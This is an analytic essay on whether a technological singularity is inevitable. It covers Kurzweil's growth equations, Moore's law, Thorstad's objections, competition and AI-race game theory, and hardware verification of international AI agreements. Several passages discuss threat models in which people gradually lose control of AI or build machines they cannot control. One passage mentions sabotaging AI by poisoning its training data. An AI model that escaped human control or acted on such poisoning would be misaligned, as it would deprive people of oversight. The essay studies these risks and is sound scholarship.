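The newest version of the case, Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), criticises two forecasts in which people slowly lose control of AI. In one, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, AI does many kinds of moderate harm at once: manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Society could survive any one of these alone, but together they wear down its ability to recover until a chain of events causes irreversible collapse.

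Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario they call "gradual disempowerment", in which companies replace workers with AI, so people matter less to the economy. AI-generated material dominates culture, and governments that run on AI no longer depend on citizens taking part. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests without anyone seizing power, and people can no longer reverse the process.

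Jedlička objects that societies in both scenarios slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks that people who lose their jobs or their say in government would organise, as the Luddites did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He sees early signs of this in hunger strikes, in attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and in the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, in which the union demanded rules on AI. He also expects countries with different institutions to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide decline unlikely.

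His most original idea is the "social singularity", a break in social life caused by people expecting the technological singularity, and strong enough to redirect AI's development before the predicted machines exist. A forecast of the singularity could then prove false because people who believed it acted to stop the singularity. Van de Poel feared the reverse, that a forecast would help bring about what it predicted. Both are possible, and much may depend on who believes the forecast first, since it would give investors a reason to spend more and workers a reason to strike.

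Jedlička proves less than he suggests, though. As he reports, Kulveit and colleagues did consider revolt, but assumed that security forces equipped with AI would suppress it. His point that people would resist does not answer their claim that the resistance would fail. Screenwriters can bargain because studios need scripts, but a strike by people whom no employer needs would put little pressure on anyone. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the Luddites was often short-lived, that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval. His argument works better as advice that people who are going to resist should do so while others still depend on them.

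### Different designs, same capability

A defender of the singularity thesis can accept nearly all of this history. With either bicycle, people would have travelled faster under their own power. Record-playback and numerical control both automated metal cutting. In another of Jedlička's examples, the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over track width in 1846, but Britain would have had railways at either width. These cases show that people could have had a different design, but not that they could have gone without the general capability, and the singularity thesis is about a capability.

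Feenberg comes close to granting this. He writes that technology could reach generally higher levels by more than one track, and that a belief in progress from lower to higher levels is not necessarily deterministic. He also observes that computers kept gaining speed, power and memory while companies struggled to work out what to use them for (though chipmakers were helping that growth along by treating Moore's law as a shared target). The existence of many tracks may strengthen the determinist's case. A government trying to stop superhuman AI would have to block every way of building it, which would be harder if there were ten ways than if there were only one.

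Langdon Winner, who is on the critics' side, raised a related difficulty in an essay about 25 years old that Zachary quotes. He wrote that the constructivists' ideas help reconstruct choices people have already made but are "distinctly impotent" on matters before us now. A historian of the bicycle knows which groups and designs turned out to matter, but a legislator thinking about AI has to guess, and she cannot learn from the bicycle's history which options are still open.

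Critics could answer that new capabilities are not developed without sponsors. Numerical control attracted almost no private money until the air force created a market for it, so at least its timing depended on a decision. But General Electric and others had already developed record-playback, which suggests that machine tools would have become automatic in some form without the air force.

The critics' case is stronger when it concerns the form a technology takes in people's lives. In automated machining, either the machinist or an office can make the tape, and for the machinist that difference is most of what matters. Human choice also matters to a singularity if its definition includes the loss of human control, because control depends on how people design and use machines as well as on how intelligent the machines are. AI that surpassed human beings but still carried out their decisions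 would be a new capability, but not a singularity in that sense. A defender of singularity theories may reply that nobody knows how to keep such machines under control, and that perhaps no design could. The history of bicycles and lathes cannot settle that engineering question. It also contains no example of a society choosing to do without a capability it could have had, which the critics need for their boldest claim.

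## The defence that technological growth follows its own law

Defenders of the singularity thesis argue that Britain would have had railways at either track width because technological growth follows a law. They say people's choices affect the details but not the trend. Ray Kurzweil has given the fullest version of this defence, and his forecast of a singularity around 2045 depends on it. He kept to that date in a later book, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*. He has published his equations, so readers can check whether they include human decisions.

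### Kurzweil's law and Kelly's technium

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each stage of an evolutionary process produces methods that speed up the next. DNA gave living things a way to record what had worked, and computer-aided design lets engineers use today's computers to build better ones. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he expects it to accelerate too. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which raises the growth rate itself. Any particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. A new method then takes over, and the overall growth continues.

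Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. Evidence that chipmakers are running out of room to shrink transistors therefore does not refute his argument.

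If growth is this fast, greatly underestimating a problem's difficulty causes only a short delay. Some scientists had suggested that structures inside neurons do far more computing than standard estimates allow. Kurzweil calculated that if the brain were a thousand times more complex than he had assumed, computers would match its capacity about nine years later than he had predicted. If it were a billion times more complex, the delay would be around 24 years.

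*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) takes Kurzweil to be claiming that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". That is a fair reading. In an interview in *The Singularity*, Kurzweil himself raised the objection from choice, asking whether war or ethical debates might thwart the growth he predicted. He answered that such debates are "like stones in a stream" and that the water runs around them. Kurzweil therefore considers human choice and concludes that it makes no lasting difference, which is the unconditional claim that the critics' objection requires.

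He does leave some room for refusal. In the 2001 essay he supports "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline under which nanotechnologists would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He thinks that giving up nanotechnology altogether is impossible, because many separate projects are pursuing it for different purposes.

In *What Technology Wants*, the writer Kevin Kelly also argues that particular technologies are inevitable, but he relies on a comparison with living things. He calls the whole system of machines, ideas and organisations that people have created the "technium". On his blog, The Technium, he says the technium's wants are "not deliberations, but rather tendencies", roughly as water tends to run downhill. In *Big Systems*, he lists among the book's claims that nobody can ban a technology and that the progression of technologies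 is inevitable.

Yet Kelly also writes that "the character of each technology is up to us". He is a determinist about whether a technology arrives but not about the form it takes, and the historians of bicycles and machine tools could accept much of that. The book's reviewer in American Scientist was not convinced that technology has its own trajectory or that its forms come in an inevitable sequence. Kelly makes his position harder to assess by describing the technium as having agency, in a passage quoted in The Common Reader's *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind*. Calling a tendency a want does not identify its cause, which must lie either in the materials or in what people do.

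### People as molecules in a gas

To explain how free and unpredictable people might produce a smooth trend, Kurzweil (2006) compares them to the molecules in a gas. Physicists can predict very precisely how trillions of molecules will behave together, even though nobody can predict the path of a single one. Similarly, he argues, all projects together produce a predictable fall in the cost of computing, even though nobody can tell which of them will succeed.

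This defence has some merit, because a total can be predictable even when the individual events behind it are not. Insurers can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. But this works only if the individual events are largely independent. Suppose several equally large investors fund a technology, and each one's spending varies by 50 per cent from year to year for its own reasons. With $n$ investors, the total varies by about $50/\sqrt{n}$ per cent, which is half a per cent with 10,000 investors but 25 per cent with four. If a government orders all of them to stop, or a crash frightens them all at once, the changes do not cancel out, however many investors there are.

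The comparison also does not fully support Kurzweil's argument. An engineer can heat a gas or let it cool without controlling any single molecule, so a system can behave predictably as a whole and still be open to human control. Central banks influence borrowing across a whole economy without knowing who will take out a loan. Judging whether people have similar control over the growth of computing requires examining what Kurzweil's equations take as given.

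### The spending term in Kurzweil's equations

The model in the 2001 essay begins with two quantities. $V$ is the power of computers per unit of cost, and $W$ is the world's knowledge of how to design and build them. Kurzweil assumes that computer power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to computer power:

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

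Together these assumptions give ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. But Kurzweil's chart showed the doubling time getting shorter. To explain this he adds a third quantity, $N$, which he defines as "Expenditures for computation". *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the fuller model:

$$N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V$$

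The solution is

$$W = W_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{c_1 c_2 c_3}{c_4}\, e^{c_4 t}\right)$$

This is double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The solution printed in the 2001 essay is a mistake. It simplifies to an exponential of $t^2$, which grows more slowly.)

Human choices enter the model through $N$, because companies, governments and customers decide how much to spend on computing. Kurzweil assumes that this spending rises at a constant percentage rate throughout, and does not derive it from the rest of the model. He argues that cheaper computing attracts more money, which is plausible but is a claim about how people respond to prices. As with the research shares in the growth model that Sandberg reviews, the equation for knowledge would still apply if people kept spending constant or cut it to zero.

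An earlier model makes a similar assumption at a different point. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) derives an ordinary Moore's law by assuming that an essentially constant number of people work at a steady pace. He then considers the case where computers alone produce the new knowledge. The number of human researchers no longer matters there, but someone still has to assign the work to the computers.

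### How much difference a decision makes

Two illustrations with invented numbers show what decisions about spending can and cannot do. Kurzweil's equations combine into

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = kNV$$

where $k = c_1 c_2$. If $kN$ stays at 0.7 a year, computer power doubles in $\ln 2/0.7$ years, or about one year, and after ten years it is roughly 1,100 times what it was. If people halve $N$, each doubling takes two years, and ten years bring only a 33-fold increase. That is a huge difference to anyone living at the time. But the same 1,100-fold increase still arrives after 20 years, and computer power stops growing altogether only if spending falls to zero.

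A cut matters even less if spending is growing exponentially, as Kurzweil assumes. Suppose spending doubles every three years and people permanently reduce it to half what it would have been. It is then always three years behind its old path, so computers reach any given level less than three years late.

The other illustration allows growth to run away. Let $A$ be the level of technology and $s$ the effort that people put into improving it:

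$$\frac{dA}{dt} = sA^2, \qquad A(t) = \frac{1}{1 - st} \quad \text{if } A(0) = 1$$

With $s = 0.1$, technology becomes infinite after 10 years. If people halve $s$ at the start, it takes 20 years. If they instead stop work for two years and then resume, it takes 12. Acting late achieves much less than acting early. If people wait until the end of year nine to halve $s$, they postpone the singularity by just one year, even though technology has grown only tenfold by then. Kurzweil's appendix includes an equation of this kind, though he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine because matter and energy appear to be finite.

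In both illustrations, a temporary cut delays a given achievement, and only a lasting stop prevents it. The runaway equation allows one exception, since gradually dwindling effort can also prevent the runaway. If $s$ starts at 0.1 and halves every five years, technology levels off at about 3.6 times its starting level. This could happen without any ban if funders gradually lost interest, which is close to what von Neumann worried about.

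Kurzweil seems to believe more than these equations support. He writes in the appendix that after a recession, even the Great Depression, the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been. His model of computing has no mechanism for such a recovery. In the model, knowledge depends on total spending so far, so a pause leaves it permanently lower by a fixed proportion, although the delay in years shrinks as growth speeds up. The equations show that progress is hard to stop with brief or partial measures if people otherwise want to continue, but not that they will want to.

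### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is the best-known part of Kurzweil's curve and the part where human planning is easiest to see. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in 1965 that he expected the number of components on a chip to double every year. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, explains that the forecast came from a graph with five points and an argument about cost. Adding components to a chip made each component cheaper, until the chips grew so large that defects in the silicon ruined too many of them. Moore found the number of components that minimized the cost per component in each year and extended the line to 65,000 in 1975.

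That forecast was quite accurate, but in 1975 Moore changed the doubling time to two years. Many later writers gave it as 18 months. People also changed which chips they counted. By the early 1980s they were applying the law to memory chips, whose repeating cells were easy to pack densely. Microprocessors would mostly have fallen below the law's predictions. Mollick concludes that several laws, each replacing the last, have come to look like one accurate law. Every version still describes exponential growth, so his history casts more doubt on the law's precision than on the growth.

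The industry then turned the forecast into a plan. In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, issued roadmaps that set out what engineers had to achieve and by when. Suppliers of chemicals and materials worked to those dates. Kelly collects the industry's comments in his essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*. Moore said in 1996 that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law, said it was about human belief and was not a law of physics.

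The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has found the same pattern in aircraft navigation. According to a review in Books & Culture, he argues in his book *Knowing Machines* that the laser gyroscope came to dominate the field largely through a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a passage that Mollick quotes, MacKenzie also complained that economists and sociologists were treating Moore's law as a natural trajectory and leaving its causes to others. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* grants that materials limit how fast engineers can learn to make smaller circuits, but adds that consumer demand and public pronouncements also influence the pace.

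Companies have even changed the pace on purpose. For about 35 years IBM improved the density of its hard disks by around 25 per cent a year, doubling it roughly every three years. Because IBM owned the patents, that pace kept its profits high. Then smaller competitors began improving their disks faster, and in 1990 IBM's managers ordered an improvement of 60 per cent a year, which halved the doubling time. By the late 1990s the rate was above 100 per cent. Mark Kryder, an executive at the disk manufacturer Seagate, guessed that the industry could double the growth rate with less than twice the research money. An executive who can do that controls something very like Kurzweil's $N$.

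### Would the growth have come without the roadmap?

Kelly accepts that money and expectations can change the slope, but he denies that they explain why the curve exists. Disk storage began to improve exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore's article. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson published curves showing that DNA sequencing was becoming exponentially cheaper, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence for it. Kurzweil's curve goes back to about 1900, when nobody could have been trying to stay on it. Kelly adds that investors would have profited just as much from a self-fulfilling prophecy about solar panels or batteries, which had improved steadily but not exponentially when he wrote.

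The argument from dates is a good one, because a roadmap cannot explain growth that began before it. The comparison with solar panels shows only that belief is not sufficient, which no sensible critic disputes. But Kelly's conclusion that the acceleration "originates within the technology" doesn't follow. People were paying engineers to build better calculators in 1900 and better disks in 1956, for commercial and military reasons that didn't depend on anyone having plotted the trend.

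A defender can build a stronger argument from those reasons than Kelly does. Kurzweil describes how they worked at one of his companies, which sold speech-recognition software. Each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last. The company could charge perhaps a quarter of the new version's price for the previous one, and it could not give away the one before that. Three main competitors survived by staying close to one another in quality, and some other companies that fell behind went out of business. With incentives like these, chipmakers would probably have produced a similar trend without a roadmap, though perhaps a slower or less regular one.

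This is the most convincing form of the defence, but it is now a prediction that people will keep choosing better computers, and no longer a claim that technology grows by a law of its own. Kurzweil similarly denies that he derives his forecasts from destiny, and calls economic imperative the primary force driving technology. A critic can then ask whether that force could weaken or whether governments could change the incentives, questions that would not make sense about a law of nature.

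### Growth that might slow by itself

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad raises different objections to the growth assumptions, which would apply even if no company or government ever tried to slow AI down. He focuses mainly on Good's intelligence explosion, which requires extremely fast growth. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Most defenders therefore assume something like the runaway equation. In Bostrom's 2014 model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

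Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that there are good reasons to expect growth to slow instead. One is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it yielded fewer than one. Another is that bottlenecks limit overall progress. If engineers cannot speed up a tenth of an algorithm's work, the whole will run at most ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. There are also physical limits, since the best transistors were already only about ten atoms wide.

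Finally, he objects that more computing power yields disappointingly little intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and other tasks.

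This argument is weaker than it looks, at least for games. On the chess rating scale, every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether progress counts as linear or exponential depends partly on the measure, and there is no agreed measure of intelligence. Thorstad also wrote in November 2022, before several years of rapid progress in AI. He can reply that he never denied growth could be fast for a while, only that it would stay fast through many rounds of self-improvement.

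His objections affect a part of the model that nobody chooses. A more general version of the runaway equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = sA^a$$

With constant effort, technology reaches infinity in a finite time only if $a$ is greater than 1. If discoveries become harder quickly enough, $a$ is 1 or less, and runaway growth never happens, no matter how determined people are to cause it. That would weaken the case for an intelligence explosion, but it would not support the claim that people are in control. Slower growth could still eventually take machines well past human ability.

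World population is Thorstad's best example of a growth curve that didn't continue. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which population would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites projections that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Much of the slowdown happened because couples decided to have fewer children, in most countries without being ordered to (China's one-child policy was the main exception). Each couple's decision was as hard to predict as the path of a molecule, yet the total followed a regular curve for decades, until people began to want smaller families.

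Thorstad also cites evidence against Kurzweil's model from research on Moore's law. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom calculated that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the old rate only because the industry put in vastly more labour and capital. In terms of the spending illustration, $k$ fell to an eighteenth, and $N$ had to rise eighteen-fold to keep the doubling time constant. Under Kurzweil's equations, in which $k$ never changes, that much extra effort should have made growth accelerate.

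The same equation implies that if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, a doubling that used to take two years would have taken 36 by 2014. The trend depended on people repeatedly choosing to spend more on research. Kurzweil answers that they had no real alternative. For example, he said in the interview that Sun Microsystems, then a large American computer maker, could not stop building more powerful computers because "it would be out of business".

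## The defence that competition overrides individual choices

Kurzweil's remark about Sun Microsystems is part of a separate defence of the singularity thesis that does not depend on a law of growth. Its supporters accept that people make choices, but they argue that a company or country that refuses a useful technology will lose to rivals that adopt it, so refusing only changes who ends up with the technology. On this view, nobody who has rivals can make the choices that would prevent superhuman AI without losing to them.

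### Vinge on whether anyone could prevent it

Vinge made the argument in 1993, in a section of his essay that asks whether the singularity can be avoided. He grants that the singularity might be technically impossible, but writes that if it "can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He argues that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law or custom against it merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

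If only one country passes the law, "someone else" could be a research programme in another country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 37 countries in 2020. But if every government passes the law, "someone else" has to be someone who breaks it. Vinge's argument therefore also depends on the claim that governments acting together could not catch and stop those who break the law, and he does not argue for that claim.

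A few paragraphs later he calls the singularity an inevitable consequence of people's natural competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology, but adds, "And yet ... we are the initiators." He writes that small things set off even the largest avalanche, and that people are free to establish initial conditions that make some outcomes less harmful than others. He admits it may be unclear which nudge is right.

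Vinge's own reasoning about competition also threatens this freedom. He says that safety rules built into a machine, if strict enough to work, would make it less able than unrestricted machines, and that competition would favour the more dangerous models. A developer who spends an extra year getting the initial conditions right gives rivals a year to catch up, just as a country that bans the technology does. Vinge can keep his exception only if making machines safe takes little time and barely reduces their ability, or if rivals accept the same rules.

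### Dafoe on scale and selection

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe developed a general theory that could support Vinge's claim about competition. He observed that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a critic's term, to dismiss claims they dislike. He proposed using it for claims that put more weight than usual on either of van de Poel's two themes, technology's autonomy and its influence on society. This makes determinism a matter of degree, so a critic can no longer refute it just by finding a decision in a machine's history.

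Dafoe also argued that determinists and constructivists, who explain technologies by the choices of social groups, can both be right under different conditions. The most important condition is the scale of analysis. Noble studied one industry over a few years and found officers, engineers and managers who could have backed a different machine. A historian comparing whole economies over a century would hardly notice these people and would mainly see that metal cutting had become automatic, because many individual choices, though real, make little difference at that scale.

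That doesn't explain why the larger pattern should be regular at all. Dafoe argues that economic and military competition constrains the paths that technology and society can take together, a view he calls military-economic adaptationism.

1. Societies and firms try different technologies and different ways of organising themselves.
2. Some of these make their users richer or stronger in war.
3. Rivals copy the successful arrangements, or lose markets, territory or independence to those who have them.
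4. After enough rounds, the successful arrangements are the ones that remain, even if few people wanted them.

Bostrom gives a historical version of this defence in "The Future of Humanity". If one country or culture stopped growth in the past, he writes, development continued elsewhere until others had enough of an advantage to invade it or force it to reform. He uses the same reasoning in "The Future of Human Evolution" to argue that only global coordination might save the ways of life that people value.

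Dafoe treats his mechanism as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which he thinks can also include constructivist theories. For example, riders' tastes and purposes could be seen as selecting the safety bicycle, while military success selects technologies in an arms race. People's freedom would then depend on what does the selecting and how harshly. A rich country with no dangerous neighbours can keep an inefficient custom for generations, but a poor country at war may not be able to.

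This is a much better explanation than Kurzweil's comparison with a gas, because it identifies what pushes people in the same direction. However, it fits superhuman AI less well than it fits railways or rifles. Selection needs many competitors and many rounds, but only a few companies and countries can afford to develop the most capable AI, and there might be only one round. If a country built a machine it could not control, and the machine destroyed that country and its rivals, competition would not have favoured anyone. So if competition is forcing developers towards superhuman AI, it must be mainly because they expect to lose if they don't build it, and they may be wrong about that.

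### Bostrom's technological completion conjecture

The longer of Bostrom's two essays titled *The Future of Humanity* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on rivalry. His technological completion conjecture is that people will obtain every possible important basic capability unless research effectively ceases. Histories like those of the bicycle and the lathe do not refute it, because it does not predict which designs people will use.

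The condition about research helps critics less than it first appears to, because stopping work in one field would not end development efforts in general. If governments ended AI research but kept funding neuroscience, statistics and chip production, the conjecture would still predict AI. Bostrom reasons that people would eventually reach the capability indirectly, or that general advances would make the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort" would be enough. To take invented numbers, if a project costs a billion dollars today and general progress halves the cost every two years, it will cost about a million dollars in 20 years. A ban would then have to restrain anyone with a million dollars to spend, rather than just a few governments and large companies.

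Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but remain out of reach however long people worked on it, or people might continue research but never develop a technology they could have developed. A permanent and effective ban on superhuman AI would be an example of the second, so he does not rule out the critics' boldest claim.

The conjecture also contains no date, and Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability does not mean people will use it in a particular way, or at all. He thinks that if history ran again, there might be no Industrial Revolution, only a slow trickle of invention. Timing matters because a delay of two centuries would have about the same effect on people alive today as a permanent refusal. A defender can cite Bostrom for the claim that superhuman AI will probably come eventually if research continues, but not for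 Kurzweil's date of 2045.

### A game with two developers

A small game with invented payoffs illustrates the argument from competition. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or to race towards superhuman AI. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so racing is better for each developer whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers choose freely and understand the situation perfectly, but neither can reach the better outcome alone. A promise to hold back does not help, because each would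 still gain by breaking it.

If an authority is certain to impose a penalty of 1.5 on anyone who races, racing yields 2.5 against a developer who holds and 0.5 against one who races. Holding yields 3 and 1 in the same cases, so it is the better choice whatever the other developer does. Any certain penalty above 1 has this effect. Competition prevents either developer from changing the outcome alone, but the two together, or a government, can still change the rules.

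The rules work only if someone detects and punishes breaches. If inspectors catch a quarter of those who race, the penalty has to exceed 4 for the expected loss to exceed 1. That penalty is more than racing alone was worth.

This defence depends on the order of the payoffs, and researchers disagree about that order. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the view they oppose with a matrix in which racing is the dominant choice, as in a prisoner's dilemma. They think this view overestimates the benefits of winning and leaves out much of the danger of racing.

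In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players face a dilemma only if unsafe play is dangerous enough. In a single round, two players who both choose the unsafe option get 2 points each, while two who both choose the safe option get 1 each, so racing is better for both. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, a player in an always-safe pair can expect 59 points, and a player in an always-unsafe pair can expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of escaping that loss. Once the risk exceeds about 13 per cent, both would be better off playing safe, though the unsafe option still earns more points in every round.

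Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and ask when holding back would serve a country's own interest. In their model two states each decide to race or to pause. The state that develops superintelligence first wins, and if it raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. The cost of the catastrophe, $C$, is measured against the value of a safe victory, which counts as 1. Take two equally capable states, a contest in which the winner takes everything, and fairly little uncertainty about the technology ($\sigma = 0.1$ in their notation). Their equations then give these results:

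- If $C$ is below about 1.6, each state does better by racing whatever the other does.
- If $C$ is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- If $C$ is above about 8.9, each state does better by pausing even if the other races.

Roussel and colleagues call the middle case a world of trust, because the states only need to have confidence in each other. They also describe a world of subversion, in which a leading state pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while a weaker one races because it sees a small chance of overtaking it.

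The result for very severe catastrophes relies on the questionable assumption that a state that pauses while its equal races can still win. In the example above, its chance is 18 per cent, so "pausing" resembles careful development more than stopping. If a state that paused had no chance of winning, its restraint would not reduce the risk at all, since the rival would still build the machine and still run the 15 per cent risk. Racing would then be the better reply to a racing rival, however terrible the catastrophe, which is close to Vinge's argument. The middle case does not depend on this assumption in the same way, and is more useful to critics.

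Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they argue that it is growing because governments increasingly recognise the danger. Most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including the first global AI safety summit and the founding of government safety institutes. They also expect that a third or fourth competitor would make a pause harder to sustain. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. This is a reason to check their reading of the politics against other sources, though it does not affect the algebra.

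### Who creates the competition

Critics can answer that competition also depends on human choices. Governments shape how companies compete when they write patent and liability law, fund research and buy products, as the American air force did with machine tools. The Factory Act bound every British mill owner, so obeying it put an owner at a disadvantage only against foreign competitors, which is why Graham talked about them.

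How far this answer applies to AI depends on who is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a claim that the existing race to AGI is between companies headquartered mostly in the United States. If so, Congress could impose the penalty from the game on most of the leading competitors, even though any one chief executive would achieve nothing by stopping alone.

Opponents of regulation reply that if the United States regulates AI, it will lose to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies in the United States, and to some extent in China, use this reply to argue against regulation at home and to reduce international initiatives to statements of principle. Announcing a hearing on AI in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulations.

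Some critics say this talk is creating the race it claims to describe. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip exports to China. But they warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story becomes widely believed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

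The evidence about China is not conclusive. Rendall and colleagues describe what China says and does in public, and a government trying to win such a race would have reasons to keep quiet. Roussel and colleagues mention that the chief executive of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This weakens the claim that only Americans are interested, although a company's plan is not a national strategy. The critics also point out that many of those who promote the story stand to profit from it, but that does not make the story false.

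Critics and defenders also both tend to miss a logical difficulty. In the two-developer game, A should race whatever B does, so claims about B's intentions should make no difference. Talk about a rival's intentions can start a race only in something like the world of trust, where each side would hold if it expected the other to hold. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and the others are right that such talk is dangerous, the situation is probably not a prisoner's dilemma, and the defence from competition is weaker than its supporters think. Talk might also change the payoffs leaders believe they face. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is a claim about the size of the prize, and in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a larger advantage for the winner makes pausing harder to justify.

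A defender could accept that the race began with exaggeration but argue that it is now real. Once two countries have each spent heavily because they feared the other, neither can safely stop without evidence that the other has stopped too, even if the fear was originally unfounded.

### Enforcing an agreement between states

The defence from competition is strongest between states. A court can punish a company that breaks its country's rules, but no court can reliably punish China or the United States. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, accept that a race to the bottom is hard to regulate beyond the borders of a sovereign state. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues explain why detecting violations comes first. Extreme shared risks have led rival powers to cooperate on arms control before, but a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot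 trust others to do the same, because holding back alone could put it at a strategic disadvantage.

Arms control inspectors have had the advantage of physical objects to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside but had different warheads. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors needed another way to tell them apart. No comparable method exists to examine an AI system and establish, to the satisfaction of experts on all sides, that it will not cause harm.

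Researchers have therefore mostly turned to the chips and data centres that developers use, which are easier to inspect than an AI system's behaviour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out three goals: finding where the computing hardware is, checking that known hardware is not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a developer's safety tests are authentic. The first would mean counting chips, much as earlier inspectors counted missiles. The second is harder, because developers can use the same chip to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one.

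Some recent work addresses that difference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip, drew while training models, serving them to users or doing unrelated work. Some of the training was hidden inside what the operator had declared to be ordinary service. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would tap the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips and keep a record that both sides could trust. Neither proposal is a working inspection system.

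*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how soon governments could use them. They could already monitor power use, analyse trade in chips, inspect sites and control exports. But the mechanisms that a treaty would need most are still in research and development. These include on-chip meters that count calculations, proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches in the hardware. A defender of the singularity thesis can fairly say that states cannot yet impose on each other the penalty in the two-developer game. Governments can decide to pay for the missing engineering, however, so its absence does not show that competition will always defeat an agreement.

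Inspection may also become harder over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually allow people to develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Such development would be the tiny effort in Bostrom's conjecture, and watching large data centres would no longer be enough to detect it. An agreement might then have to restrict research as well as hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines such restrictions and warns that studies of verification could also help people evade them. Whistleblowers might become more important as the hardware became harder to spot, and Baker and colleagues consider ways to protect them from their own governments.

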